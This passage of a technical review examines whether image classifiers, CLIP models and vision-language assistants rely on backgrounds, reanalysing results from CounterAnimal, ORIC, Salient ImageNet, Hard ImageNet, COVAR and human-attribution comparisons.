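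Other results more closely link a network's accuracy on backgrounds alone to the harm it suffers from misleading backgrounds. The network that Xiao and colleagues trained on Mixed-Rand was barely better than chance on backgrounds alone, and it had almost no background gap. Fatima and colleagues took objects from ten classes that are hard to identify from the background, nine of them dog breeds, and pasted them onto scenes from the classes that are easiest to identify that way. Three networks did far worse on these composites than on a general set with random backgrounds. This suggests that informative backgrounds do more harm when they are wrong, but small dogs of similar breeds are also hard to tell apart on any background.

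Fatima and colleagues also shrank each object and pasted it onto either its own filled-in scene or a random one. With centred objects covering a sixteenth of the image, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 38.6% on the object's own scene to 8.7% on random scenes. Accuracy fell from 49.1% to 13.2% for a more accurate ResNet-50 trained with stronger data augmentation, and from 44.8% to 7.2% for a still more accurate CLIP-pretrained ViT-B. Both more accurate models lost more than the standard ResNet-50 at all three object sizes tested, in percentage points and in probits. Three models are too few to establish a general trend, but for small objects, these two benefited more from a matching scene when the object was still visible.

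## Comparing natural photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds

Researchers can also compare ordinary photographs of the same kind of animal in different places, such as polar bears on snow and polar bears on grass. These photographs have no pasting artefacts, and they show the kinds of unusual settings that might appear in practice.

The drawback is that the animal changes along with the background. A flamingo photographed against water is usually standing, while one photographed against the sky is flying. Leaves often hide part of an animal in a tree. In the two-cue model, a composite reverses the background's contribution from *b* to −*b* and leaves the object evidence *m* alone, but natural photographs can change both. If the object evidence is *m*₁ on common backgrounds and *m*₂ on uncommon ones, the drop in accuracy on the probit scale is

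2*b* + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)

A model could have a smaller drop because it uses the background less, or because it is better at recognising animals in awkward poses. Converting to probits doesn't separate these explanations.

### How CounterAnimal sorts its photographs

The main test of this kind is CounterAnimal. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built it in four steps:

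1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each of many ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. They removed photographs that were mislabeled, damaged or ambiguous, along with those where something largely hid the animal or where it took up too little of the picture.
3. They labeled the background of each remaining photograph by hand, using 14 categories such as water, snow, sky and tree.
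4. They ran one CLIP model, a small ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M (about 400 million captioned images from the web), on the photographs. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

The resulting dataset has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model used for the selection correctly classified 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

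This procedure doesn't guarantee that the easy background is the more common one, so Wang and colleagues checked with a search tool for web images used in AI training. By their counts, the easy background was more common for 36 of 44 animals, so "common" and "uncommon" are reasonable names for most pairs but not all. For example, they found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass, but slightly more arctic foxes on grass than on snow.

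### Larger CLIP models and better data

Every CLIP model loses accuracy on the hard group. The table shows this loss for models of different sizes trained on LAION-2B (about two billion captioned images), and for ViT-L/14 models trained on different datasets. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are web collections filtered for quality. The last column converts the published accuracies to probits.

| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Drop (probits) |
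|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 0.54 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 0.50 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 0.45 |
| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 0.49 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 0.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 0.53 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's private data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 0.52 |
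| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 0.47 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 0.40 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on spurious features. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, the accuracy drop shrinks by 47% in percentage points but by 23% in probits. With ViT-B/16's probit drop, ViT-bigG/14 would have lost 14.5 points instead of 10.6. Compression of the percentage scale at higher accuracy therefore accounts for 5.5 of the 9.4 points of improvement, and the other 3.9 remain after converting to probits.

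The benefit of size is less consistent in other models. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 loses fewer points than its smaller ViT-B/16 (15.1 against 16.5), but its drop is larger in probits (0.52 against 0.45). But among OpenAI's five CLIP ResNets, the drop shrinks from 0.59 probits for the smallest to 0.42 for the largest.

Adding data of the same kind helps little. LAION-2B is about five times as large as LAION-400M, yet training on it lowers ViT-L/14's drop by only 1.6 points, or 0.03 probits. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the model used to select the photographs was trained on LAION-400M. Wang and colleagues left LAION-400M out of their scaling comparisons for that reason. Like Geirhos and colleagues, they suggest that a larger collection can repeat the same associations.

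Filtered data appears to help more. Training on DataComp-1B instead of LAION-400M nearly halves the drop in percentage points and lowers it by about a quarter in probits. The advantage is less clear for the smaller ViT-B/16, whose drop is 0.49 probits with DataComp-1B, 0.50 with DFN-2B and 0.45 with OpenAI's data. The OpenAI model has the smallest drop of the three even though it is the least accurate.

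A model's accuracy can also drop by fewer percentage points because it was low to begin with. A ViT-B/32 trained on a subset of 14 million DataComp images loses 14.3 points, compared with 22.2 for the same design trained on all of DataComp-1B, but it recognises only 25.9% of the animals in the easy group.

Wang and colleagues also plotted hard accuracy against easy accuracy and compared each model with the general trend. Model size and data quality still helped more than the amount of data.

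### ImageNet models against CLIP models

The study claims that classifiers trained only on ImageNet are more robust to uncommon backgrounds than CLIP models. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 have almost the same accuracy on the easy group (85.0% and 85.4%), but on the hard group the ImageNet model's accuracy drops by 10.0 points and the CLIP model's drops by 15.1.

This comparison is unfair to CLIP because the researchers used a CLIP model's errors to choose which photographs counted as hard. That model's accuracy drops by 30.2 points on the hard photographs, more than that of any of the other 27 CLIP models in the study. A ViT-B/16 trained on the same data drops by 20.9 points. The choice of photographs also depends on how the researchers worded the prompt. When they averaged over 80 prompts instead of using only "A photo of" followed by the class name, the same model's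 drop shrank to 23.5 points. For some classes, other models do better on the hard photographs. For example, beavers on grass are in the hard group, but the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M recognises them more often than beavers in water (85.0% against 75.7%).

Wang and colleagues wanted a test aimed at CLIP because earlier tests had targeted ImageNet models. Their results support the claim that CLIP's background associations differ from those of ImageNet models, but showing that one family relies less on backgrounds in general would require photographs selected without using models from either family.

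Their appendix has a second version, CounterAnimal-I, with backgrounds that are harder for ImageNet models. Its hard ostriches, for example, stand among rocks instead of in water. Here the ranking reverses:

| Model | Training | CounterAnimal drop (points) | CounterAnimal drop (probits) | CounterAnimal-I drop (points) | CounterAnimal-I drop (probits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 0.36 | 18.4 | 0.61 |
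| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 7.7 | 0.34 | 12.7 | 0.53 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 20.0 | 0.54 | 16.5 | 0.43 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 10.6 | 0.42 | 12.4 | 0.45 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 15.1 | 0.52 | 14.1 | 0.45 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, DataComp-1B | 9.4 | 0.40 | 11.8 | 0.48 |

The second version also casts doubt on the scaling results. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, the drop still shrinks when measured in percentage points, but it grows slightly in probits, from 0.43 to 0.45. DataComp-1B also loses its advantage over OpenAI's data.

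The same pattern appears across the 20 CLIP models that differ from the selecting model in both design (ViT-B/32) and training data. On CounterAnimal, the correlation between a model's accuracy on the easy group and its probit drop is −0.65, so better models have smaller drops. On CounterAnimal-I, the correlation is −0.03. A likely reason is that weaker CLIP models make many of the same mistakes as the weak CLIP model used to choose CounterAnimal's photographs. If so, better models seem to rely less on backgrounds partly because they share fewer of the selecting model's mistakes.

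The improvement is more robust among the 15 ImageNet-trained models. On CounterAnimal, the probit drop falls from 0.51 for AlexNet to 0.34 for ConvNeXt-L, and the correlation between drop and easy accuracy is −0.83. On CounterAnimal-I, the drops are larger but the correlation is still −0.62. CounterAnimal is the fairer test for these models because none of them was used to choose its photographs. More accurate ImageNet classifiers therefore lose less when an animal appears in an unusual place, and compression does not explain all of the difference. This could still be because they handle difficult views of the animal better.

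Wang and colleagues also prove that a simplified linear version of CLIP will make many errors when the background conflicts with the caption, if the background has a strong signal and almost always agrees with the caption in training. So matching images to captions does not by itself prevent a model from learning the background. The proof does not show that CLIP should do worse than a classifier trained on labels.

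### How much of the drop comes from the background

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) removed the backgrounds from the photographs to test whether they caused the whole drop for a CLIP ViT-L/14. They outlined the animal with a segmentation program, which divides a photograph into separate objects, then painted everything else grey, cropped the picture around the animal and enlarged it to full size. The gap between the two groups fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. They conclude that the hard photographs may be harder by roughly 8 to 10 points for reasons other than the background.

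The segmentation program proposes several outlines for each photograph, and the researchers used the true label to pick the one that gave the correct class the highest probability. A real system could not do this because it would not have the label. But the gap was almost the same, 8.8 points, when they instead picked the outline that gave the least uncertain predictions from a group of models, which doesn't require the label.

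At face value, the background causes up to 6.5 of the 15.0 points, or 43%. The true share could be lower because cropping also makes every animal fill the frame, so part of the reduction could come from removing differences in size. It could be higher if the program outlines animals less accurately in unusual settings, such as among branches, because bad outlines would add errors to the hard group.

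Rubinstein and colleagues also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the animal's outline as an extra input and leaves the background visible. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 84.4% on the easy photographs and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the hard ones, so the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. In probits, the gap barely changed (0.50 before and 0.51 after). This is weaker evidence that the hard animals are intrinsically harder, because the model could still use the background.

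Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, estimated a much smaller role for the background. They hid groups of similar patches from a CLIP ViT-B/16 to find which parts of a photograph supported its answer, then checked whether those parts lay on the animal or the background. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 6.23% and 7.26%, respectively, to the background and describe these proportions as nearly identical.

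These must be percentages of the errors, not of all photographs, because confusion between similar-looking classes accounts for 60.4% of CounterAnimal cases in the same analysis, which is more than the model's error rate on either group. As a share of all photographs, background-driven errors rise from about 2.0% in the easy group to 3.4% in the hard group. That is a substantial relative increase, but it accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate.

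This method probably misses some of the background's effect. It looks for what supported the wrong answer, but an unusual background can also cause an error by failing to support the right one. For example, a model that normally distinguishes jaguars from cheetahs partly by the water behind the jaguar may call a jaguar in a tree a cheetah because of the animal's spots. The audit would count this as a confusion between similar animals, although the model would have been right with the usual background. Greying out the background captures this kind of error, which may be one reason why Rubinstein and colleagues' estimate is higher.

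According to both studies, most of the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal could come from something other than the background. A difference between two models' drops is therefore weak evidence that one relies more on backgrounds than the other, especially when the difference is as small as the 0.12 probits between ViT-B/16 and ViT-bigG/14.

### Background labels on ImageNet's own photographs

ImageNet-X labels ImageNet's validation photographs for 16 kinds of variation, including pose, size, lighting and background, without selecting photographs by one model's errors. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) uses ten of these kinds to compare 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 other ImageNet models. For each, it plots accuracy on the photographs with that label against accuracy on all of ImageNet-X, using probit axes.

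CLIP models did better than other models of the same overall accuracy on six of the ten, including texture, shape and unusually small objects. They did worse on pose and on partly visible objects. On background, they followed the same trend as the other models, which fits neither the view that CLIP training greatly reduces background reliance nor the view that it increases it. The weakness on pose and partly visible objects might also help explain why CLIP models struggle with CounterAnimal's hard photographs, in which animals may be flying, climbing or behind branches.

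At the same overall accuracy, CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data did better on the background photographs than those trained on LAION. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed one trend, so more images from the same source raised accuracy on the background photographs only about as much as expected from the rise in overall accuracy. On CounterAnimal, the results for data quantity are similar, but those for data source are mixed. OpenAI's data gives a smaller probit drop than LAION-2B for ViT-B/16 and a slightly larger one for ViT-L/14.

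All kinds of model were about as accurate on photographs labeled for background as they were overall, but less accurate on those labeled for size, shape or texture. These results show that background variation within ImageNet does little harm to accuracy. Tu and colleagues suggest that models see so many backgrounds in training that they learn to give context less weight. But a distinctive background may still fit the label, so ImageNet-X is a weak test of what happens when the background is typical of another class.

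### Assistants shown objects in unexpected places

General vision-language assistants combine an image encoder with a large language model to answer questions about pictures. The language model might help them recognize an object despite a misleading background, but it might also strengthen their associations between objects and scenes.

Wang and colleagues tested two early assistants on CounterAnimal, giving them 20 easily confused animal names to choose from. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on the easy group to 39.7% on the hard group, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. With the same 20 choices, a CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of image encoder LLaVA uses, fell from 87.6% to 75.2%. The assistants' drops were smaller than CLIP's both in percentage points and in probits (0.21 and 0.27, against 0.47). However, the assistants failed to recognise most of the animals in either group, and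 noise alone can shrink a probit drop, so these results do not show that adding a language model reduces background reliance.

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) is a newer test with 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs, such as "Is there a train in the image?" Half the questions concern an object that is present but unexpected, such as a train in an office. To find these objects, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph and kept the smaller objects that it judged unlikely to appear with them. The other half concern an absent object that would suit the scene, such as a ball on a baseball field. The researchers used CLIP to select the absent objects that best matched a similar photograph.

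In a preliminary experiment, four assistants answered 50 ordinary questions about a set of photographs almost perfectly, with F1 scores between 96 and 100. F1 combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, and random guessing would score about 50. When the researchers asked about less expected objects in the same photographs, the scores fell to between 58 and 61. They attribute the fall to the mismatch between the objects and the scene, because the photographs were identical. But the objects were different, and some may have been smaller or harder to see.

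The full test gives partial information on object size. For objects that were present, the table shows how much less often four assistants found them in ORIC than in POPE, an earlier test whose objects suit their scenes.

| Assistant | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3-Chat | 29.5 points | 24.4 points | 22.2 points |
| InternVL3-9B | 18.7 points | 12.8 points | 9.9 points |
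| GPT-5 | 10.4 points | 16.8 points | 10.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.0 points | 12.0 points | 11.2 points |

All four assistants did worse on ORIC than on POPE at every object size, so small objects alone do not explain the drop. GPT-5 found 94.3% of large objects in POPE and 84.3% in ORIC. Emu3-Chat, the weakest of the four, lost the most. In this small group, the better assistants handled unexpected objects better, but the four also differ in architecture and training.

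Size alone does not appear to determine the result. VILA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, both with 13 billion parameters, had overall F1 scores of 60.4 and 74.4. Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, scored 79.6, slightly above GPT-5 at 78.6, while EVE, with 7 billion, scored 51.6. These models come from different families, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. Doing so would require testing several sizes of one assistant with the same training. All of these assistants date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

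GPT-5's score has the same kind of problem as CLIP's on CounterAnimal, because GPT-5 helped choose the unexpected objects. The test therefore contains objects that it had already judged unlikely from the rest of the scene. GPT-5 found 70.9% of them, compared with 74.6% for Qwen3-VL, but was better at rejecting absent objects (88.6% against 84.7%). The two models' order might have been reversed if a different model had chosen the questions.

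Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL on 600 questions of the same type about other photographs, rewarding it for correct answers. Its F1 score rose from 79.6 to 82.8. Most of the gain came from rejecting absent objects, where its accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.8%. It found 75.9% of the unexpected objects that were present, up from 74.6%.

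## Measuring which parts of the image drive the prediction

When an animal appears in an unusual place, its pose and visibility often change along with the background. Researchers can avoid this problem by altering one region of a single photograph, or by tracing which regions support the model's answer. Both approaches compare the background directly with the object, so they can help show whether better models use the background less or the object more.

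### Relative foreground sensitivity

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, the researchers added random noise to the object in one copy of a photograph and to the background in another. They combined the two accuracies into a score called relative foreground sensitivity:

relative foreground sensitivity = (*a*_bg − *a*_fg) / (2 × the smaller of *ā* and 1 − *ā*)

Here *a*_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, *a*_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and *ā* is their average. If a model scores 0.8 with a noisy background and 0.6 with a noisy object, the average is 0.7. The denominator is twice the smaller of 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.6, so the score is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The denominator is the largest gap that the average allows, since two accuracies that average 0.7 can be no further apart than 1.0 and 0.4. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means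 that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does.

When the average is above 0.5, the formula reduces to the difference between the two error rates divided by their sum. A score of 0.33 then means the model makes twice as many errors when the noise is on the object as when it is on the background, whether the rates are 40% and 20% or 4% and 2%. The score compares the effects of noise in the two regions but doesn't measure how much the noise hurts accuracy overall.

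The score can therefore rise even as a classifier uses the background more. In the two-cue model, if noise completely erases a region, the weak classifier scores 0.29 and the strong one 0.86, although the strong one has more background evidence.

The score also depends on errors unrelated to noise. If the model in the example mislabeled another 6% of photographs under both conditions, its accuracies would be 0.74 and 0.54 and its score would fall to 0.28.

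### Noise tests on RIVAL10

The researchers built a dataset, RIVAL10, for this test. It has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as bird, truck and ship, and paid workers outlined the objects by hand. The researchers froze each pretrained model, trained a new final layer on the ten classes, and tested the model at seven noise levels. Without noise, every model was more than 90% accurate, which they consider essentially a control for classification ability. The control is imperfect, however, because error rates still ranged from 0.3% to 8.2%.

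Larger models kept more of their accuracy under noise, and size helped transformers more than ResNets. The score is meant to cancel out this gain in general resistance to noise.

Whether transformers or ResNets have higher relative foreground sensitivity depends partly on how much noise the researchers add. The transformers' sensitivity was sometimes lower at low noise levels, but it rose as the noise increased, while that of the ResNets stayed about the same.

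Training made a large difference. DeiT, a transformer trained only on ImageNet with heavily altered copies of the photographs, scored much lower than ViT, which has a similar design but was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The base-sized versions have almost the same accuracy on RIVAL10 (99.7% and 99.6%), so accuracy cannot explain the gap. The researchers suspect the heavy alterations caused it, but ViT's larger pretraining dataset could also be responsible.

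Contrastive training, the matching method behind CLIP and SimCLR, generally lowered the score too. Adversarially trained ResNets, which learn from images altered slightly to cause mistakes, scored lowest. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked relying on backgrounds with being vulnerable to such alterations.

A drop in accuracy after adding noise to a region is good evidence that the model was using something there, although the noise can also introduce misleading patterns. If accuracy doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may ignore the region or may still recognise, for example, a beach through the noise.

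### Salient ImageNet

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the noise test to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 42 models. Outlining every object by hand would have been expensive, so they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to find the regions to test. For each class, they took the five internal features that contributed most to the network's predictions and asked workers whether each feature showed part of the object or something else. They called the features on the object "core" and the others "spurious". Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious.

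The test adds noise either to a slightly enlarged core region or to everything outside it. Relative core sensitivity has the same formula as relative foreground sensitivity, with the core region in place of the whole object. One ResNet-50's features define the core region, so a model that used another part of the object could appear to be using the background.

Transformers averaged 0.23 and convolutional networks averaged 0.41. Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features. The table shows 11 of the models. Its last column gives the accuracy lost with noise on the core divided by the accuracy lost with noise outside it, calculated from the published figures.

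| Model | Accuracy without noise | Loss, noise outside core (points) | Loss, noise on core (points) | Relative core sensitivity | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.4% | 6.7 | 37.2 | 0.42 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.46 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 82.0% | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.31 | 5.1 |
| DeiT-T/16 | 86.8% | 3.4 | 11.6 | 0.20 | 3.4 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 93.1% | 1.6 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 3.7 |
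| DeiT-B/16 | 95.8% | 1.1 | 4.1 | 0.22 | 3.7 |
| Swin-T | 92.2% | 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.23 | 7.9 |
| Swin-B | 92.9% | 1.4 | 4.7 | 0.17 | 3.5 |
| ViT-S/16 | 87.6% | 8.4 | 27.2 | 0.31 | 3.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.7% | 5.2 | 17.2 | 0.27 | 3.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 7.3 | 17.7 | 0.14 | 2.4 |

DeiT-B/16 lost only 1.1 points from noise outside the core, while ResNet-50 lost 7.8, so the low scores of transformers do not mean that this noise harms them more. DeiT-B/16 scores lower because noise anywhere in the image has little effect on it, so errors it would have made without noise make up much of the denominator. The ratio of losses excludes those errors, and on that measure the two models are much closer (3.7 and 4.5).

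The same correction changes the result for adversarial training. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a lower relative core sensitivity than the standard one but a slightly higher ratio of losses. Adversarial training lowers the ratio for ResNet-18. These ratios are rough, particularly where the losses are small. Four convolutional networks were more accurate with noise outside the core than with no noise.

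CLIP has the lowest score and the lowest ratio in the table. But it was classifying zero-shot, while the other models had trained on the test photographs, which come from ImageNet's training set. This gives the other models an advantage unrelated to backgrounds.

Singla and colleagues found that model size had only small and inconsistent effects on relative core sensitivity, which rose slightly with size in DeiT and fell in Swin and ViT. Patch size had a larger effect. Increasing ViT's patches from 16 to 32 pixels across lowered the average score from 0.29 to 0.19, and the score also fell on RIVAL10.

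The researchers also showed that a network can rely less on the background without becoming much more accurate. They trained a ResNet-50 on images with noise outside the core and penalized it for sensitivity to pixels there. Accuracy with noise outside the core rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, while ordinary accuracy rose only from 74.4% to 75.0%. Accuracy with noise on the core fell from 12.1% to 9.0%, so the network had not simply become better at tolerating noise.

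### Hard ImageNet

For 15 ImageNet classes, including ski, snorkel and hockey puck, workers judged all five features to be spurious. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) outlined these objects by hand and used the outlines to compare a ResNet-50 with DeiT-Small, a transformer of similar size. The table shows the results after the researchers trained a new final layer for the 15 classes.

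| Measure | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original photographs | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy, object painted grey | 75.9% | 84.2% |
| Accuracy, object's box painted grey | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy, object's box filled with nearby background | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| Relative foreground sensitivity, milder noise | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Relative foreground sensitivity, stronger noise | −0.27 | −0.35 |
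| Overlap between attribution map and object | 18.4% | 20.9% |

DeiT-Small, the more accurate model, is much better than ResNet-50 at naming the missing object from its surroundings. Its advantage on the probit scale is 0.27 on the original photographs and 0.43 when nearby background fills the object's box. Its relative foreground sensitivity is about the same as ResNet-50's under milder noise and lower under stronger noise. This comparison therefore provides no evidence that the more accurate model relies less on backgrounds. Two models are too few to tell whether accuracy, architecture or training explains the difference.

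The negative scores mean that noise on the background lowered accuracy more than noise on the object. This is partly because the objects are small, so noise on them changes fewer pixels. Moayeri and colleagues also tested noise with the same total strength in both regions. The scores were still mostly much lower than on RIVAL10, except for models with a retrained final layer at low noise levels.

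### Tracing CLIP's errors by masking clusters

An attribution map assigns each part of an image a score for its influence on the model's answer. Many methods make such maps by covering regions with black, noise or blur, but the result can depend on the replacement. Agarwal and colleagues, whose audit of CounterAnimal used the same technique, instead stop CLIP from using selected patches:

1. They group the image's patches into clusters with similar internal representations, so that one cluster might cover a swan and another the water.
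2. For one cluster at a time, they set the attention given to its patches to zero in every layer. Attention controls how much information each patch passes to the rest of the network.
3. They measure how far the image's similarity to a class name falls.
4. They divide each cluster's fall by the total over all clusters to get its importance.

The maps were tested by removing pixels from most to least important and measuring how quickly CLIP's accuracy fell. Accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over the removal process, was 18.1% with these maps and 24.6% with those of the next best method. A lower figure is better because accuracy falls faster when the removed pixels are ones that CLIP relied on.

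The researchers then made a map for each wrong answer and used a segmentation program to separate foreground from background. They called an error background-driven if the important regions mainly overlapped the background. For other errors, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the predicted and correct classes look alike. If so, they counted the error as fine-grained confusion.

The method's "background" excludes other foreground objects as well as the labeled one, because the program was told to include them in the foreground. An error caused by a bucket beside the labeled object therefore counts as foreground-driven. The method also examines only wrong answers, so it misses photographs that CLIP labels correctly because of the background.

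### Do larger CLIP models make fewer background-driven errors?

Agarwal and colleagues applied this method to COVAR, a test set they built from 50 photographs in each of 33 ImageNet classes. They used an image-editing model to give every object 20 new backgrounds, including a desert, a living room and a railway track, which produced 33,000 images. They also made versions with other changes, such as a smaller object or a new viewpoint, and tested 18 CLIP variants.

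As in the CounterAnimal audit, the reported percentages for background-driven and fine-grained errors must be shares of the errors, because for 17 of the 18 models they add up to more than the error rate.

Multiplying the fraction of errors driven by the background by the error rate gives background-driven errors as a share of all images. The last two columns of the table show this share, first for objects at normal size and then for objects shrunk within a larger scene.

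| CLIP model | Training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, all images | Background-driven errors, shrunken objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's data | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 29.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's data | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 25.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's data | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% | 21.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% | 38.4% |
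| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% | 22.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 20.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% | 24.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 21.7% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that scaling alone cannot reduce reliance on backgrounds. The results for objects at normal size support this. The three LAION-2B models make background-driven errors on 6.5% to 6.8% of images, and the rate does not fall as the models get larger. The largest is 1.9 points more accurate than the smallest, but only because it makes fewer errors of other kinds. Among the models trained on OpenAI's data, ViT-L/14 makes background-driven errors at almost the same rate as ViT-B/16, although it is 4.3 points more accurate.

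The results for shrunken objects fit the claim less well. Background-driven errors fall from 24.8% of images for ViT-L/14 to 21.7% for ViT-bigG/14. With OpenAI's data, they fall from 25.4% for ViT-B/16 to 21.6% for ViT-L/14. Larger models seem to perform better when little of the object's detail is visible, though they still make many background-driven errors.

The training data makes a modest difference. For ViT-L/14 and objects at normal size, background-driven errors range from 5.9% with DataComp-1B to 7.4% with OpenAI's data.

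The researchers also conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on backgrounds. When trained on DataComp-1B, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are almost equally accurate on the new backgrounds, but ViT-B/32, which has larger patches, makes background-driven errors on 10.4% of images, compared with 6.3% for ViT-B/16. When trained on OpenAI's data, however, the two models make about the same number of these errors. Smaller patches help with both training sets when the objects are shrunk.

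Part of this effect could come from the measurement. The DataComp-1B ViT-B/32 divides an image into 64 patches, while ViT-B/16 uses 196. A larger patch is more likely to contain both object and background, which makes it harder to tell which the model used. But OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has even fewer patches and shows no excess of background-driven errors at normal size, so having few patches cannot fully explain the effect.

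### Removing the background for encoders and assistants

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compared CLIP's representation of a composite image with the sum of its representations of the object alone and the background alone. The two were similar for CLIP and the related SigLIP 2, across a range of model designs. Information about the background therefore remains in the representation that these models compare with class names, which helps explain why background-driven errors persist.

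*NearID* (2026) provides a rare comparison of different sizes within one family of assistants, Qwen3-VL. The models had to tell apart individual objects that look almost identical and appear in the same setting. Removing the background improved the score by 11.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 13.5 for the 8-billion and 5.5 for the 30-billion. The smaller gain for the largest model suggests that it was less distracted by the background, which is also the researchers' interpretation. But recognising an individual object is a different task from naming its class, and three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

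A background can help assistants or distract them. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested assistants such as LLaVA and InstructBLIP and found that plain black or white backgrounds improved recognition. But when the researchers covered the object with a silhouette, the models did better with the original scene than with no background.

### Do more accurate networks look where people look?

If more accurate networks relied more on the object, as people do, their attribution maps should look more like maps of what people consider important. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 84 networks. The human maps came from ClickMe, a game in which players revealed the parts of a photograph they thought would help a computer recognise the object. People mostly chose parts of the object, such as an animal's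 face or the blade of a shovel, and their maps included less of the surroundings than the networks' maps did.

The researchers mapped how much a small change in each pixel would change a network's output. They correlated this map with the human one and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. A score of 100% would mean that the network's map matched the human map as closely as the maps from the two halves matched each other.

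DenseNet121 had the highest agreement with people, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored only 22%, the same as BagNet33, whose accuracy is 63%. Only half of the 84 networks beat a control that used the average human map, which favours the centre, for every photograph.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks, including newer ones pretrained on much larger datasets. As accuracy increased, agreement with people again rose and then fell. It peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. Training data and methods helped predict agreement among the less accurate networks, but not among the more accurate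 ones.

The decline could have causes other than greater reliance on backgrounds. Linsley and colleagues list background textures among the features that accurate networks use, but their score combines every kind of disagreement between networks and people. If people chose a dog's face and a network used its fur, the score would be lower even if the network ignored the background. Fel and colleagues also raise the possibility that the most accurate networks exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, which could include cues on the object itself.

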